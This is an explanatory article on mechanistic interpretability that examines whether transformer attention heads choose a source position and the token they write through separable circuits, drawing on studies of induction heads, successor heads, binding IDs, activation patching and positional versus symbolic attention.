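# Whether transformer models choose a position and a token with separate circuits

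## What it would mean to choose position and token separately

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current language models. It reads a text and assigns a probability to every word or piece of a word that could come next. Often the right continuation already appears in the text and the model only has to repeat it, as when a story has introduced two people and the next word is one of their names. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what trained networks compute, have used such cases to ask whether a transformer finds the right place and produces the right word in separate computations or a single one.

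*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) uses the short prompt "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" The answer is "Ann" only because that name is in the clause with "pie", so the model must somehow find that clause. It must also use that location to give "Ann" a high score, since its output is a score for every entry in the vocabulary. A model could get either part wrong. It could find the right clause but answer "pie", or it could be ready to repeat a name but choose "Pete".

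### The parts of a transformer

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token at that position, and every later component adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information between positions. Each head weights the positions up to the current one by how well they match it, then adds a transformed mixture of their contents to the residual stream at the current position. MLP layers transform the residual stream at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into logits, one score per vocabulary token, and converts the logits into probabilities.

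Every component acts by addition, so the logits are, apart from a normalisation step, a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the initial token vector (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). It therefore makes sense to ask which part did what. Only attention heads move information across positions, so anything about "Ann" that reaches the question mark has come through heads, although MLP layers may have changed it before or after.

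A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one name-repeating behaviour of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, mostly to 26 attention heads. Much of the evidence for such claims comes from two interventions, ablation and activation patching. Ablation replaces a component's contribution with zero, an average or a value from another prompt. If the model then does worse at a task, it was relying on that component. Activation patching copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the second run's answer changes, the change indicates what information the copied value carried.

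### Three senses of position, two roles of a token

"Position" can mean an index in the text or a rank in a list. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, "Ann" is the fifth token of the example and the second name. Adding "I see that" to the front of the prompt raises the index to eight but leaves the rank at two.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, used this manipulation to test whether a model encodes an item's index in the prompt or its rank in the list. They gave Meta's Llama 2 7B lists such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and found a direction in its middle layers along which the rank of the box increases. Filler words of varying length at the start of the prompt shifted every index, but the value along this direction had almost no correlation with filler length and a high correlation with rank.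 Because filler moves the whole list without changing the spacing between items, they also repeated dummy clauses so that boxes of different rank stood at the same index, and the ordering survived. An internal signal of this kind is an order marker, also called an ordering ID or a positional index.

In its remaining sense, a position is the place an attention head copies from, which may not be where the answer appears. By the time the model reaches the question, earlier heads may have gathered information about a whole clause into the residual stream at the clause's last noun, so a later head can get information about Ann by reading at "pie". Positions cannot attend to later ones, so nothing at "Ann" can record that "pie" follows. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that in prompts of this form the model first uses "pie" to retrieve a pointer to Ann, then uses the pointer to retrieve the name.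 One answer may therefore depend on more than one source position.

Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from using "position" in these different senses. *Mixing Mechanisms* uses "positional" to mean retrieval by the rank of the clause. The previous-token heads in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) are positional with respect to the index: in models of about a billion parameters, a handful of heads attend almost exclusively to the previous token. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) also mean the index when they report "position independence" in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* They altered the position information of two names inside the model until the names had traded places, and the model's pairing of names with countries hardly changed. Models can therefore retrieve items by clause rank even if the pairing does not depend on the index.

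A smaller ambiguity is that "token" can mean the word the model searches for or the word it outputs. In the example, "pie" is the search word, or key, and "Ann" is the output. The question determines these roles, and "What does Ann love?" reverses them. An experiment that changes how a model handles the token "Ann" therefore shows little until it is clear which role the change affected.

### Two splits

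Choosing a position (selection) determines which source position the model reads, and choosing a token (writing) determines what that position then adds to the output.

A separate distinction, within selection, is between location and content. A head selects by location if its attention depends only on where a token is, and by content if it depends only on what the token is. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) make this distinction exact in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* by shuffling the earlier tokens. If the attention scores stay at the same positions, the head selects by location; if they move with the tokens, it selects by content. (They call the content-based behavior "symbolic"; other papers use "lexical" or "semantic".) In the example, "read the name in the second clause" is selection by location, which here means rank, and "read the name that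 goes with pie" is selection by content.

A model could separate selection from writing without separating location from content, or the reverse. Suppose a model scores each clause by a blend of its rank and its words that no analysis can separate, then copies the name from the clause with the highest score. Selection and writing are separate in this model, because the copying works the same way for any clause, but location and content are not. Now suppose that one group of heads responds to the second clause and another to the word "pie", and that researchers can disable either group alone. Suppose also that each group raises the score of "Ann" in the same operation that registers the clause, so researchers could not direct a group to a different clause and have it return the name there. Location and content are separate here, but selection and writing are not. Evidence that a model keeps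 an order marker apart from word meaning is therefore relevant to the split between location and content, but does not by itself show whether the model chooses a place before it chooses a word.

What one component writes can help determine which position another selects. In the GPT-2 small circuit, the heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads write a signal at the final position, and name mover heads in later layers use it to choose which name to attend to. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar chain, in which one step retrieves an order marker and the next uses it to locate the word. Whether a head selects or writes therefore depends on the output being considered, which for the main question is the answer token.

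### Four grades of separation

Researchers who say that two jobs are separate may mean any of four things. The strongest is a claim about how the model divides its parts between the jobs, and the weakest is true of every attention head by construction.

The strongest claim is that different components do the two jobs. One set of heads or layers would find Ann's clause, and an entirely separate set would raise the score of "Ann". The GPT-2 small circuit comes close, since the S-inhibition heads steer attention and the name movers copy the name, but the name movers also carry out the final read and so take some part in selecting the position. The claim fails if the components whose removal disrupts the choice of position are largely the same ones whose removal disrupts production of the token. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a failure for a different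 pair of jobs. The study looked for sets of heads whose removal made models answer like people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, two language disorders that follow brain damage. Excluding heads tied in both rankings, the two sets shared 383 heads, compared with 156 expected by chance.

Tests for separate subnetworks can also give mixed results. *Break It Down* (2023) describes experiments that isolated a subnetwork for one subroutine, removed it and tested whether the network could still perform another. In some networks, both subroutines passed this test. In one case, a subroutine concerned with contact was in a small subnetwork of its own, while one concerned with number was spread more widely.

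This grade can hold even if the same heads serve several tasks or a model keeps working after an ablation. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that heads which detect a repeated word overlap heavily between a task in which the repetition marks a name to ignore and one in which it helps to mark a word to copy. These heads do the same job in both tasks, which is compatible with different heads doing different jobs. A model that keeps working after an ablation may still have been using the part that was removed. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads that normally do little of this work took over the copying.

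A weaker claim is that the two jobs share components but use different directions inside them. The residual stream is a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and one vector can hold the sum of several signals. Feng and Steinhardt proposed exactly such a sum for prompts that pair people with countries. On their account the activation at a country's token is

Γ(*a*, *k*) = *f*(*a*) + *b*(*k*),

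where *a* is the country, *k* is a label for the pair to which it belongs, and *f* and *b* turn each into a vector. They estimated the difference between *b*(1) and *b*(0) by averaging over many prompts, then used it to exchange the labels of two countries in LLaMA 30B while leaving the countries' own vectors alone. Accuracy on the original pairings fell from 0.99 and 1.00 for the two people to 0.00 and 0.03. Exchanging the people's labels as well restored it to 0.97 and 0.99, and random vectors in place of the label vectors did almost nothing.

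Two functions can be separable in this sense even when they don't have separate units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports language models in which the same units help process both syntax and meaning, yet researchers could disrupt either one and spare the other by intervening on directions that span multiple units. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of units for causal analysis, explains more generally that the features that matter need not correspond to individual neurons.

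The claim about directions fails if the direction for "second" depends on which word is second, so that a vector estimated from some names misdirects the model on others. It also fails if every direction that changes the selected position also changes the word produced from that position. Positive results need as much scrutiny as negative ones, because patching a subspace can produce an interpretability illusion, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns.

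A still weaker claim is that some intervention affects one job but not the other, whichever components or directions are responsible. For example, the donor prompt "Tim loves ale, Joe loves tea. Who loves ale?" has the answer Tim, in the first clause. Suppose we copy an internal value from this run into the run on Pete and Ann. If the value carries the finished answer, the model will produce "Tim". If it carries only the place, the model will produce "Pete", which is not the answer to either question.

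Prakash and colleagues found this signature in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, another Meta model, using stories about characters who fill containers with drinks. In their example, the original answer was "coffee" and the donor's answer was "tea". Patching the residual stream at the final token at any layer from 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", the drink at the place in the original story that the donor's question referred to. Patching after layer 56 produced the donor's answer, "tea" in this example, in all 80 story pairs. Because the experiment replaced the whole vector at the final token, it separates the place from the word by layer but leaves open whether they occupy different directions. Prakash and colleagues got the same outcome when they patched smaller subspaces, which is evidence that the directions do differ. A model whose answer changed directly from "Ann" to "Tim" at some layer,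 with no patch ever producing "Pete", would count against selective effects.

The weakest version of the claim is only about the algebra of the weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that where a head reads from is "completely separable" from what it reads and how it writes it. One product of weight matrices, the query-key (QK) circuit, determines which positions the head attends to, and another, the output-value (OV) circuit, determines what it writes from them. This is true of every attention head even before training, so it cannot show that a model has learned to separate the two steps. The two circuits may also use the same information, as in a head that attends to names and copies them.

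The factorisation still has consequences that an observation could contradict. In a one-layer model without MLP layers, a head's effect has roughly the form

*f*(*a*, *b*, *c*) = *f*₁(*a*, *b*) · *f*₂(*a*, *c*),

where *a* is the token it reads, *b* the current token and *c* the output. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must then also favour "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". A single head that raised the two correct phrases and not the two wrong ones would refute the factorisation for that head. Elhage and colleagues frequently found the errors that it predicts. A larger model can avoid them by combining several heads and MLP layers, and in that case the algebraic split still holds for each head and no longer describes the computation as a whole.

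## How attention heads select a source position and write a token

The algebraic split between selection and writing comes from the order in which an attention head does its arithmetic. A head has four weight matrices, *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O*, which training sets and which then stay the same for every prompt. At the current position *i* the residual stream holds a vector *x*ᵢ, and at each position *j* that the head can read it holds a vector *x*ⱼ. The head first gives each of those positions a score:

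*s*ᵢⱼ = (*Qx*ᵢ) · (*Kx*ⱼ) / √*d*

The vector *Qx*ᵢ is the query and *Kx*ⱼ is the key. Their dot product is larger the more closely they align, and *d* is the number of dimensions they have, often 64 or 128. (In many current models the score also depends on the distance between the two positions, because a rotary position embedding, or RoPE, rotates the query and the key.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

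*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ)

Finally, the head adds a weighted sum over the sources to the residual stream at the current position:

*h*ᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ *OVx*ⱼ

Here *V* compresses each source vector into a short value vector, and *O* expands the result back to the width of the residual stream.

An attention head uses *Q* and *K* only to compute the scores, and *V* and *O* only in the final sum. If the head's inputs are held fixed, changing *V* or *O* doesn't affect the attention weights, while changing *Q* or *K* affects the weights but not what each source position would add if it received all the weight.

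### A worked example

Suppose a head can read from only two earlier tokens, "Monday" and "March", with attention scores of 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39, or about 0.88, and 1/8.39, or about 0.12. Suppose also that the head copies tokens, and would add 4 to a token's logit if that token received all the weight. The head then adds about 3.5 to the logit of "Monday" and 0.5 to that of "March". If the two logits were otherwise equal, this gap of about 3 would make "Monday" about 21 times as likely as "March".

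Swapping the attention scores reverses the result without changing what the sources write. The OV circuit can also change while the scores stay the same, so that each source raises the logit of the next item in its sequence.

| Setting | Weight on "Monday" | Weight on "March" | Added to the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, scores 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Monday +3.5, March +0.5 |
| Copying, scores 0 and 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Monday +0.5, March +3.5 |
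| Next item, scores 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | Tuesday +3.5, April +0.5 |

Adding a source lowers the weight on the others. If a third token with a score of 2 joins the first setting, the weight on "Monday" falls to 0.47 and its contribution to 1.9, although nothing about "Monday" has changed. Elhage and colleagues note that a source's weight depends on every available source, but once that weight is set, the source's effect on the output depends only on the source itself.

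They also describe how to hold selection fixed in a real model by recording every head's attention weights in one run, then using them in a second run in place of the weights the model would have computed. A new input in the second run can't change where any head reads, but it can still affect the output through what the heads write, the MLP layers, and the current token's own vector, which also reaches the logits directly. In a model with no MLP layers, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens, apart from normalisation, so one can calculate what each token contributed.

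Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model of this kind were copying to a significant degree. Multiplying a head's OV circuit through the vocabulary gives a table of roughly 50,000 by 50,000 entries, each of which is the amount that attending to one token changes the logit of another. They measured copying with a summary statistic based on the table's eigenvalues. The statistic is strong evidence that a head copies on average, but attending to some tokens may still lower those tokens' own logits.

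The QK circuits of these heads mostly attended to tokens that could plausibly come next, so the QK and OV circuits had learned to fit each other. For example, the name "Ralph" is usually a single token that includes the space before it, but after an opening quotation mark it splits into "R" and "alph". On reaching "R", some heads attend back to the whole name and raise the logit of "alph". The two circuits use separate matrices, but neither would be much use without the other, because the QK circuit finds a word that begins with the fragment and the OV circuit turns that word into its remainder.

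### Successor heads

Heads like the one in the last row of the table exist in trained models. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that read a token such as "Monday" and raise the logit of "Tuesday". They tested what each head writes without testing how it selects a position. They assumed that the head attends entirely to one token and computed what the OV circuit would then add to the logits. The head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a larger value than any other day. A successor head is one that passes for more than half of a set of numbers, number words, ordinals, days, months, abbreviations and letters. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

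Successor heads show that a model can read one token in order to produce another. When a model repeats a name, the token at the source and the token in the output are the same, and high attention to "Ann" is easy to mistake for a decision to say "Ann". A successor head separates the two. (Some heads go further and lower the logit of the token they attend to, which researchers call copy suppression.)

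The OV circuit does only part of the conversion. Gould and colleagues had to pass each token through the model's first MLP layer before applying the OV circuit, so the path they tested runs from the token's initial vector through that layer and then the head to the logits. They found that the MLP layer's output vectors can be split into one part for an item's place in its sequence and another for the sequence itself, so that the vector for "February" is roughly a part for "second" plus a part for "month".

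Gould and colleagues also found directions in these vectors for the last digit of a number, and used them to edit what the head wrote. Starting from the vector for "fifth", they subtracted a multiple of the direction for 5 and added the same multiple of the direction for 7. The head then favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, these edits worked in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers 20 to 29. They worked much less well when the new digit was smaller, which Gould and colleagues attribute to a bias in the heads towards larger numbers. Successor heads also do other tasks, so the label describes only one thing their OV circuits do.

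### Separate matrices, shared inputs

The key and value at a source position are computed from the same residual-stream vector, *x*ⱼ, so replacing this vector can change both how much attention the position receives and what it adds to the output. To change only selection, an experimenter has to alter the queries, keys or attention weights; changing only writing requires altering the values while keeping the attention weights fixed.

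Measuring the output has a similar problem, because the head multiplies the weight by what the source writes. Suppose an intervention on the copying head above lowers its contribution to the logit of "Monday" from 3.5 to 1.8. Each source may now be writing half as much, or the weight on "Monday" may have fallen from 0.88 to 0.44. An experiment that measures only the logit of the correct answer, "Monday", can't distinguish these cases. Measuring the logit of "March" as well would distinguish them, because the head's contribution to it falls to about 0.2 if the sources write less and rises to about 2.2 if the weight has moved to "March".

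A head may also not be the right unit of analysis. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) used singular value decomposition to split each QK, OV and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small into a sum of simple maps, each from one direction to another. They then trained a mask to keep as few of these directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. With about 9% of the directions, the model chose between two names with an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model.

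Ahmad and colleagues examined head 6 of layer 9, one of the name movers in that task, in more detail and found directions inside it that respond to different things. One gives names positive values (3.5 on average) and action words such as "went" negative values (−4.4 on average). Another responds strongly to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one prompt, its value was 5.2 for the first "Kevin" and 2.1 for the second. A third gives the first token of any sequence a value 20 to 25 times as large as those of the other tokens. A single head can therefore respond to both a token's identity and its position. These findings are mostly correlational, though. The mask shows that a small set of directions can roughly reproduce the behaviour, but Ahmad and colleagues say that the causal role of each direction has yet to be established. They tested only GPT-2 small.

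One function can also be spread across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic update, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for a layer of an 18-layer transformer. The replacement had 100,000 features, each meant to capture one recognisable pattern of information movement. Each feature had its own detector at the source, output and mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to a single head's pattern, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. In a separate experiment on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, describing both layers jointly took roughly half as many active features as describing them separately.

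Jermyn and colleagues also asked whether the conditions for moving information are linked to the information that moves. Features learned by taking both into account did somewhat better than features learned without regard to movement, and they concluded that the two are "likely coupled". The evidence is modest, since one comparison favoured the joint features only slightly, and they ask readers to treat the whole update like early results shared at a lab meeting.

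This coupling is compatible with the algebra, because training can produce separate matrices for selection and writing without pairing every kind of selection with every kind of writing. In the heads that complete "Ralph", it paired one kind of selection with one kind of writing. Most of the methods in the update take the attention patterns from the original model as given, so they reveal little about selection itself. Jermyn and colleagues identify why models attend where they do as the main remaining problem.

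### How heads combine into an induction circuit

In a model with several layers, a later head can use an earlier head's output to compute its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. Q-composition and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to. V-composition changes what information it passes on, and the two heads then act much like one head that moves information in two hops.

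The standard example of K-composition is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains the tokens A B and later A again, the circuit predicts B. For example, if a text mentions "Ann Lee" and reaches "Ann" again some sentences later, the circuit predicts "Lee".

1. At "Lee", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes a signal into the residual stream that amounts to "the token before this one was Ann".
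2. At the second "Ann", an induction head forms a query from the current token. The query matches the key at "Lee", because that key carries the signal about the preceding token.
3. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the token at the position it has found, which raises the logit of "Lee".

The residual stream at "Lee" now records that the token is "Lee" and that "Ann" came before it. The induction head uses the signal about the preceding token to select the position and the signal about the current token to determine what to write. If an experimenter could swap only the signals about preceding tokens between two positions, the circuit should read from the other position and copy the token there.

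The previous-token head only helps select the source position. The induction head makes the final match and also copies the token, so no head in this circuit produces the answer without also choosing a position.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account by giving a two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times. The sequence had no grammar or common phrases, yet the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Their weights also had the form the account requires, with the QK circuit, including the previous-token step, favouring matches between identical tokens and the OV circuit favouring copying. When the current token has no earlier occurrence, these heads attend to the first token of the text and add almost nothing, because the value vector there is small. A large attention weight alone is therefore weak evidence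 that a source matters to the output.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, also found this wiring without starting from a particular behaviour. Wang scored every pair of components in seven models by how well the directions one writes line up with the directions the other reads. In GPT-2 small, a previous-token head in layer 4 had the highest K-composition score with each of the model's five induction heads.

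The map also suggests that earlier heads are better placed to steer the attention of later heads than to pass content through them. In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs aligned significantly more than chance for K-composition and 34% significantly less, compared with 25% and 65% for V-composition. All seven models, the largest of which was Pythia-6.9B, showed the same tendency. These scores come from the weights alone, so they show which connections are possible, not how much a model uses them on a given text.

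The five induction heads are only part of the mechanism. Wang tested GPT-2 small on blocks of 128 random tokens, each followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better the model predicted the copy than the original. Freezing the outputs of the five induction heads at their averages removed 60.8% of this gain. Freezing a group of 30 heads that the map had placed together, including those five, removed 94.7%, while freezing random sets of 30 heads in the same layers typically removed about 2%. Most of the additional heads have little effect individually, and a search for heads with the textbook attention pattern would miss them.

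### Counting the heads in larger models

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives counts for three models that use about a billion parameters per token. A head counted as an induction head if it gave the token after the earlier occurrence at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. For previous-token heads, the threshold was 100 times. The test used 2,000 sequences of filler containing A B and then a second A. It removed each group of heads and measured how often the model's top prediction was B.

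| Model | All heads | Previous-token heads | Induction heads | Accuracy, intact | Without previous-token heads | Without induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 8 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 9 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 8 | 4 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 0.00% |

Removing either group of heads nearly abolishes the behaviour, as the three-step circuit predicts. In Pythia 1B the two groups have no heads in common, so this is reasonable evidence that one set of heads only prepares the selection and a different set completes it. The groups partly overlap in the other two models.

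Even the intact models were right at most 5% of the time, which is far above the 0.01% expected from guessing among the 9,900 tokens in use but leaves little room to measure partial damage. The number of induction heads also depends on the threshold. Lowering it from 50 to 10 raises the count in Pythia 1B from 3 to 11, while in OLMo 1B the two most selective heads already account for nearly the whole effect. In OLMoE, removing the same number of random heads from the same layers cut accuracy to 1.30%, so the damage there is less specific than it appears in the table.

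In a check on Pythia 1B with the lower threshold, removing randomly chosen heads from the same layers also raised accuracy, to an average of 8% over eight draws and to 36% in the draw originally reported. Some heads apparently suppress the induction answer on this test, so accuracy depends on more than whether the circuit is present.

Accuracy also doesn't show whether the model failed to select the right position or failed to copy the token. Without the previous-token heads, the induction heads should still be able to copy, but from the wrong position. Without the induction heads, the signals about preceding tokens should still be present but unused. Both failures appear in the table as a score near zero. Distinguishing them would require recording where the remaining heads attend or which wrong token the model produces.

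### Copying tokens and copying words

The circuit described so far copies one token at a time. Many words consist of several tokens, and a translation may have a different number of tokens from the original, so it is unclear how this circuit could help with anything but verbatim repetition. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or their meanings. They call the first kind token induction heads and the second concept induction heads.

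The researchers identified token and concept induction heads by activation patching in four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt contained a sequence twice, and the other had the same second half but a scrambled first half, which left nothing to copy. They copied each head's output from the intact prompt into the scrambled one. A token induction head is one whose output raises the probability of the next token when the sequence is random. To find concept induction heads, they ended the sequence with a word of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then patched each head at the position before "w" and measured the probability of the second token, "ax". A head that already promotes "ax" at that point is probably carrying the word as a unit. As a control, they measured how much heads promoted the second of several random tokens, and the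 largest effects were at most a third as big.

Token induction heads mostly attend to the token about to be copied, while concept induction heads mostly attend to the last token of the word. Earlier work found that models tend to store information about a whole word at its last token. Few heads ranked near the top for both types.

Feucht and colleagues tested token induction heads and concept induction heads by giving the models a list of ten words followed by the start of a matching list, which might contain translations, synonyms, antonyms or the same words again. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads of each kind with averages. In Llama-2-7b, removing token induction heads broke the copying of nonsense tokens but not the tasks that could be done by meaning. Removing concept induction heads damaged performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms, but the model could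 still copy verbatim. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal, as expected if either kind of head can do so.

Removing 32 token induction heads also changed how models reproduced longer passages. When asked to repeat a literary sentence, Llama-2-7b paraphrased it, reordering the clauses and omitting some words. Llama-3-8b replaced a Python loop with a more compact expression that builds the same list. Both outputs mostly preserved the meaning but not the exact tokens.

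This pattern is a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one task and damage to another part impairs a different task. It separates copying tokens from copying meanings, but not selection from writing, because each route has its own selection and writing steps, and removing a head removes both. The routes illustrate the coupling that Jermyn and colleagues suspected, since heads that read the next token write that token, and heads that read the end of a word write its meaning.

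The concept route, however, shows that writing a token can have separable parts. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt that translated a word from Spanish to Italian and patched them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese, most strongly when they patched 80 heads. They also patched the outputs of function vector heads, which convey the task the model should perform, from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one. This changed the output language to English but kept the German word's meaning. The token therefore depended on both the meaning from the concept heads and the language from the function vector heads.

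The two routes separate more cleanly in some cases than in others. Removing token induction heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b than in the other three models. Removing concept heads separated translation from verbatim copying less sharply when every word was a single token, perhaps because token heads can help translate such words. Some heads also have more than one role. One of the top token induction heads in Llama-2-7b attends to the ends of words as well as to the next token, and in both Llama models the highest-scoring concept induction head is also the highest-scoring function vector head.

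## Selecting by location and selecting by content

A head's QK circuit alone determines whether it selects by location or by content, so we cannot infer what the head writes from how it selects.

### Two shuffling tests

Urrutia and colleagues turn the shuffling of earlier tokens into two exact tests. Keep the current token fixed, and let *s*(*x*ₖ, *j*) be the score the head would give to the vector from position *k* if that vector stood at position *j*. The head acts positionally on an input if, for all earlier positions *j* and *k*,

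*s*(*x*ₖ, *j*) = *s*(*x*ⱼ, *j*),

so that a position keeps its score whichever token occupies it. The head acts symbolically if

*s*(*x*ⱼ, *k*) = *s*(*x*ⱼ, *j*),

so that a token keeps its score wherever it goes.

The same head may select by location on one prompt and by content on another, so both labels describe a head on a particular input. For example, when all the earlier tokens have the same key, a RoPE head can only act positionally, because the sources differ only in location. A head with no position encoding acts symbolically on every input.

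A head that passes both tests can't favour any source. Suppose "Pete", "Ann" and "Joe" are at positions 1, 2 and 3. If the head acts positionally, "Ann" would get the same score at position 1 as "Pete" does. If it also acts symbolically, moving "Ann" from position 2 to position 1 wouldn't change its score. So "Pete" and "Ann" have equal scores in their actual positions, and the same argument applies to "Joe". Each name gets a third of the attention that doesn't go to the current token.

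Urrutia and colleagues prove a version of this for heads that only come close to passing. Let *T* be the average squared change in a position's score when a shuffle puts another token there, and *P* the average squared change in a token's score when a shuffle moves it. Then

Var(*s*) ≤ *T* + *P*,

where Var(*s*) is the variance of the scores of the earlier tokens. They call this the positional-symbolic exclusion principle. The proof splits the difference between two tokens' scores into two steps, first replacing the token and then moving it. If neither step changes the score much, the two scores can't be far apart. A head that gives scores of 0, 0 and 3 to three positions, whatever tokens they hold, has a variance of 2, with *T* = 0 and *P* = 4.

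### Heads that use both

The theorem shows that a head cannot be both purely positional and purely symbolic unless its attention is uniform. It allows heads that are neither, and such a head may still handle location and content separately.

The first layer of GPT-2 small has heads of this kind. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector before the first layer, so the score is roughly a content term plus a location term. (The split is approximate because a normalisation step rescales the sum.) Softmax turns the sum into a product:

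weight on position *j* ∝ exp(content term) × exp(location term)

The location term alone gives the head's positional kernel, which is the attention pattern the head would have if every token in the text were the same.

Three of the twelve heads in this layer have kernels concentrated on about the last five tokens, while the kernels of six others fade over about 50. The content and location terms can vary independently. For example, heads 1 and 5 both attend mainly to earlier copies of the current token, but head 1 attends more to nearby copies, while head 5 attends almost equally to copies at any distance.

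This decomposition becomes less reliable in later layers because the model builds its own signals about position. Early heads can compute the order of tokens because attention runs only backwards. In informal tests, giving each group of ten adjacent positions the same position vector hardly changed GPT-2 small's output.

### Swapping pairs in Gemma

Few trained heads pass either shuffling test exactly, so Urrutia and colleagues devised a score for each test. They divide a prompt into blocks, swap two of them, and measure the average attention to each block before and after the swap. The positional score is the cosine similarity between the pair of averages before the swap and the pair after it, with both pairs listed in order of position in the prompt. The symbolic score is calculated the same way, but with the first pair reversed, to match what the second pair would be if attention had followed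 the blocks. Each score is an average over many swaps, with more weight given to swaps between blocks that receive very different attention.

These invented weights for a single swap show how the scores behave:

| Type of head | Weights before | Weights after | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location only | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Content only | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.60 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
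| Both equally | 0.60, 0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Uniform | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the third row, location and content both favoured the first block before the swap, but favoured different blocks after it. A head with two fairly high scores may therefore barely distinguish between sources, or it may use both location and content.

Urrutia and colleagues applied the scores to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers and 8 attention heads per layer. Their prompt listed 256 name-colour pairs, such as "Alice likes the color Red", and asked for one person's colour. They treated each pair as a block and swapped pairs among nine evenly spaced places in the list.

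Heads in early layers tended to have high positional scores, and heads in late layers high symbolic scores. The two scores were negatively correlated across heads, as expected from the exclusion principle. Symbolic behaviour predominated when the question was about the first pair in the list, and gradually gave way to positional behaviour for pairs nearer the end. The number of "positional heads" counted in a model therefore depends partly on the prompts.

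The result also depends on whether the experimenter shuffles the text or the vectors that reach the head. For example, a head might attend to whichever clause carries the order marker for "second". If the experimenter swaps the clauses in the prompt, earlier layers reassign the markers, attention stays on the second clause, and the head looks positional. If the experimenter swaps only the vectors entering the head, the marker moves with its vector, attention moves with it, and the head looks symbolic. In later layers, "content" can therefore include order information that the model computed earlier.

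### Fast and slow rotations

In models with RoPE, location and content don't enter the score as separate terms. RoPE splits the query and the key into pairs of dimensions and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. It turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate in each plane. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the result in polar form. Leaving out the division by √*d*, the score is

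*s* = Σ_c *m*_c cos(*θ*_c Δ + *φ*_c).

Here Δ is the source's position minus the current position, and *θ*_c is the rate of rotation in plane *c*. The other two quantities depend on the query and key vectors: *m*_c is the length of the query's arrow times the length of the key's, and *φ*_c is the angle of the key's arrow minus the angle of the query's, both measured before rotation.

The cosine in each plane's contribution depends on both location and content. If a plane turns by 0.1 radians per token, turning the key's arrow by 0.3 radians has the same effect on that plane's contribution as moving the source three positions later. A head therefore can't distinguish a different token from a different position using that plane alone. *LLM Biases* (2026) reaches the same conclusion through its own derivation, reporting that it is difficult to isolate "a clean positional factor" in the RoPE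 score.

A head can still select almost entirely by location or almost entirely by content. If all the keys in a plane have the same length and direction, *m*_c and *φ*_c are the same for every source and only location matters. If the plane turns so slowly that *θ*_c Δ stays near zero, only content matters. Training can arrange the vectors to separate location from content, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

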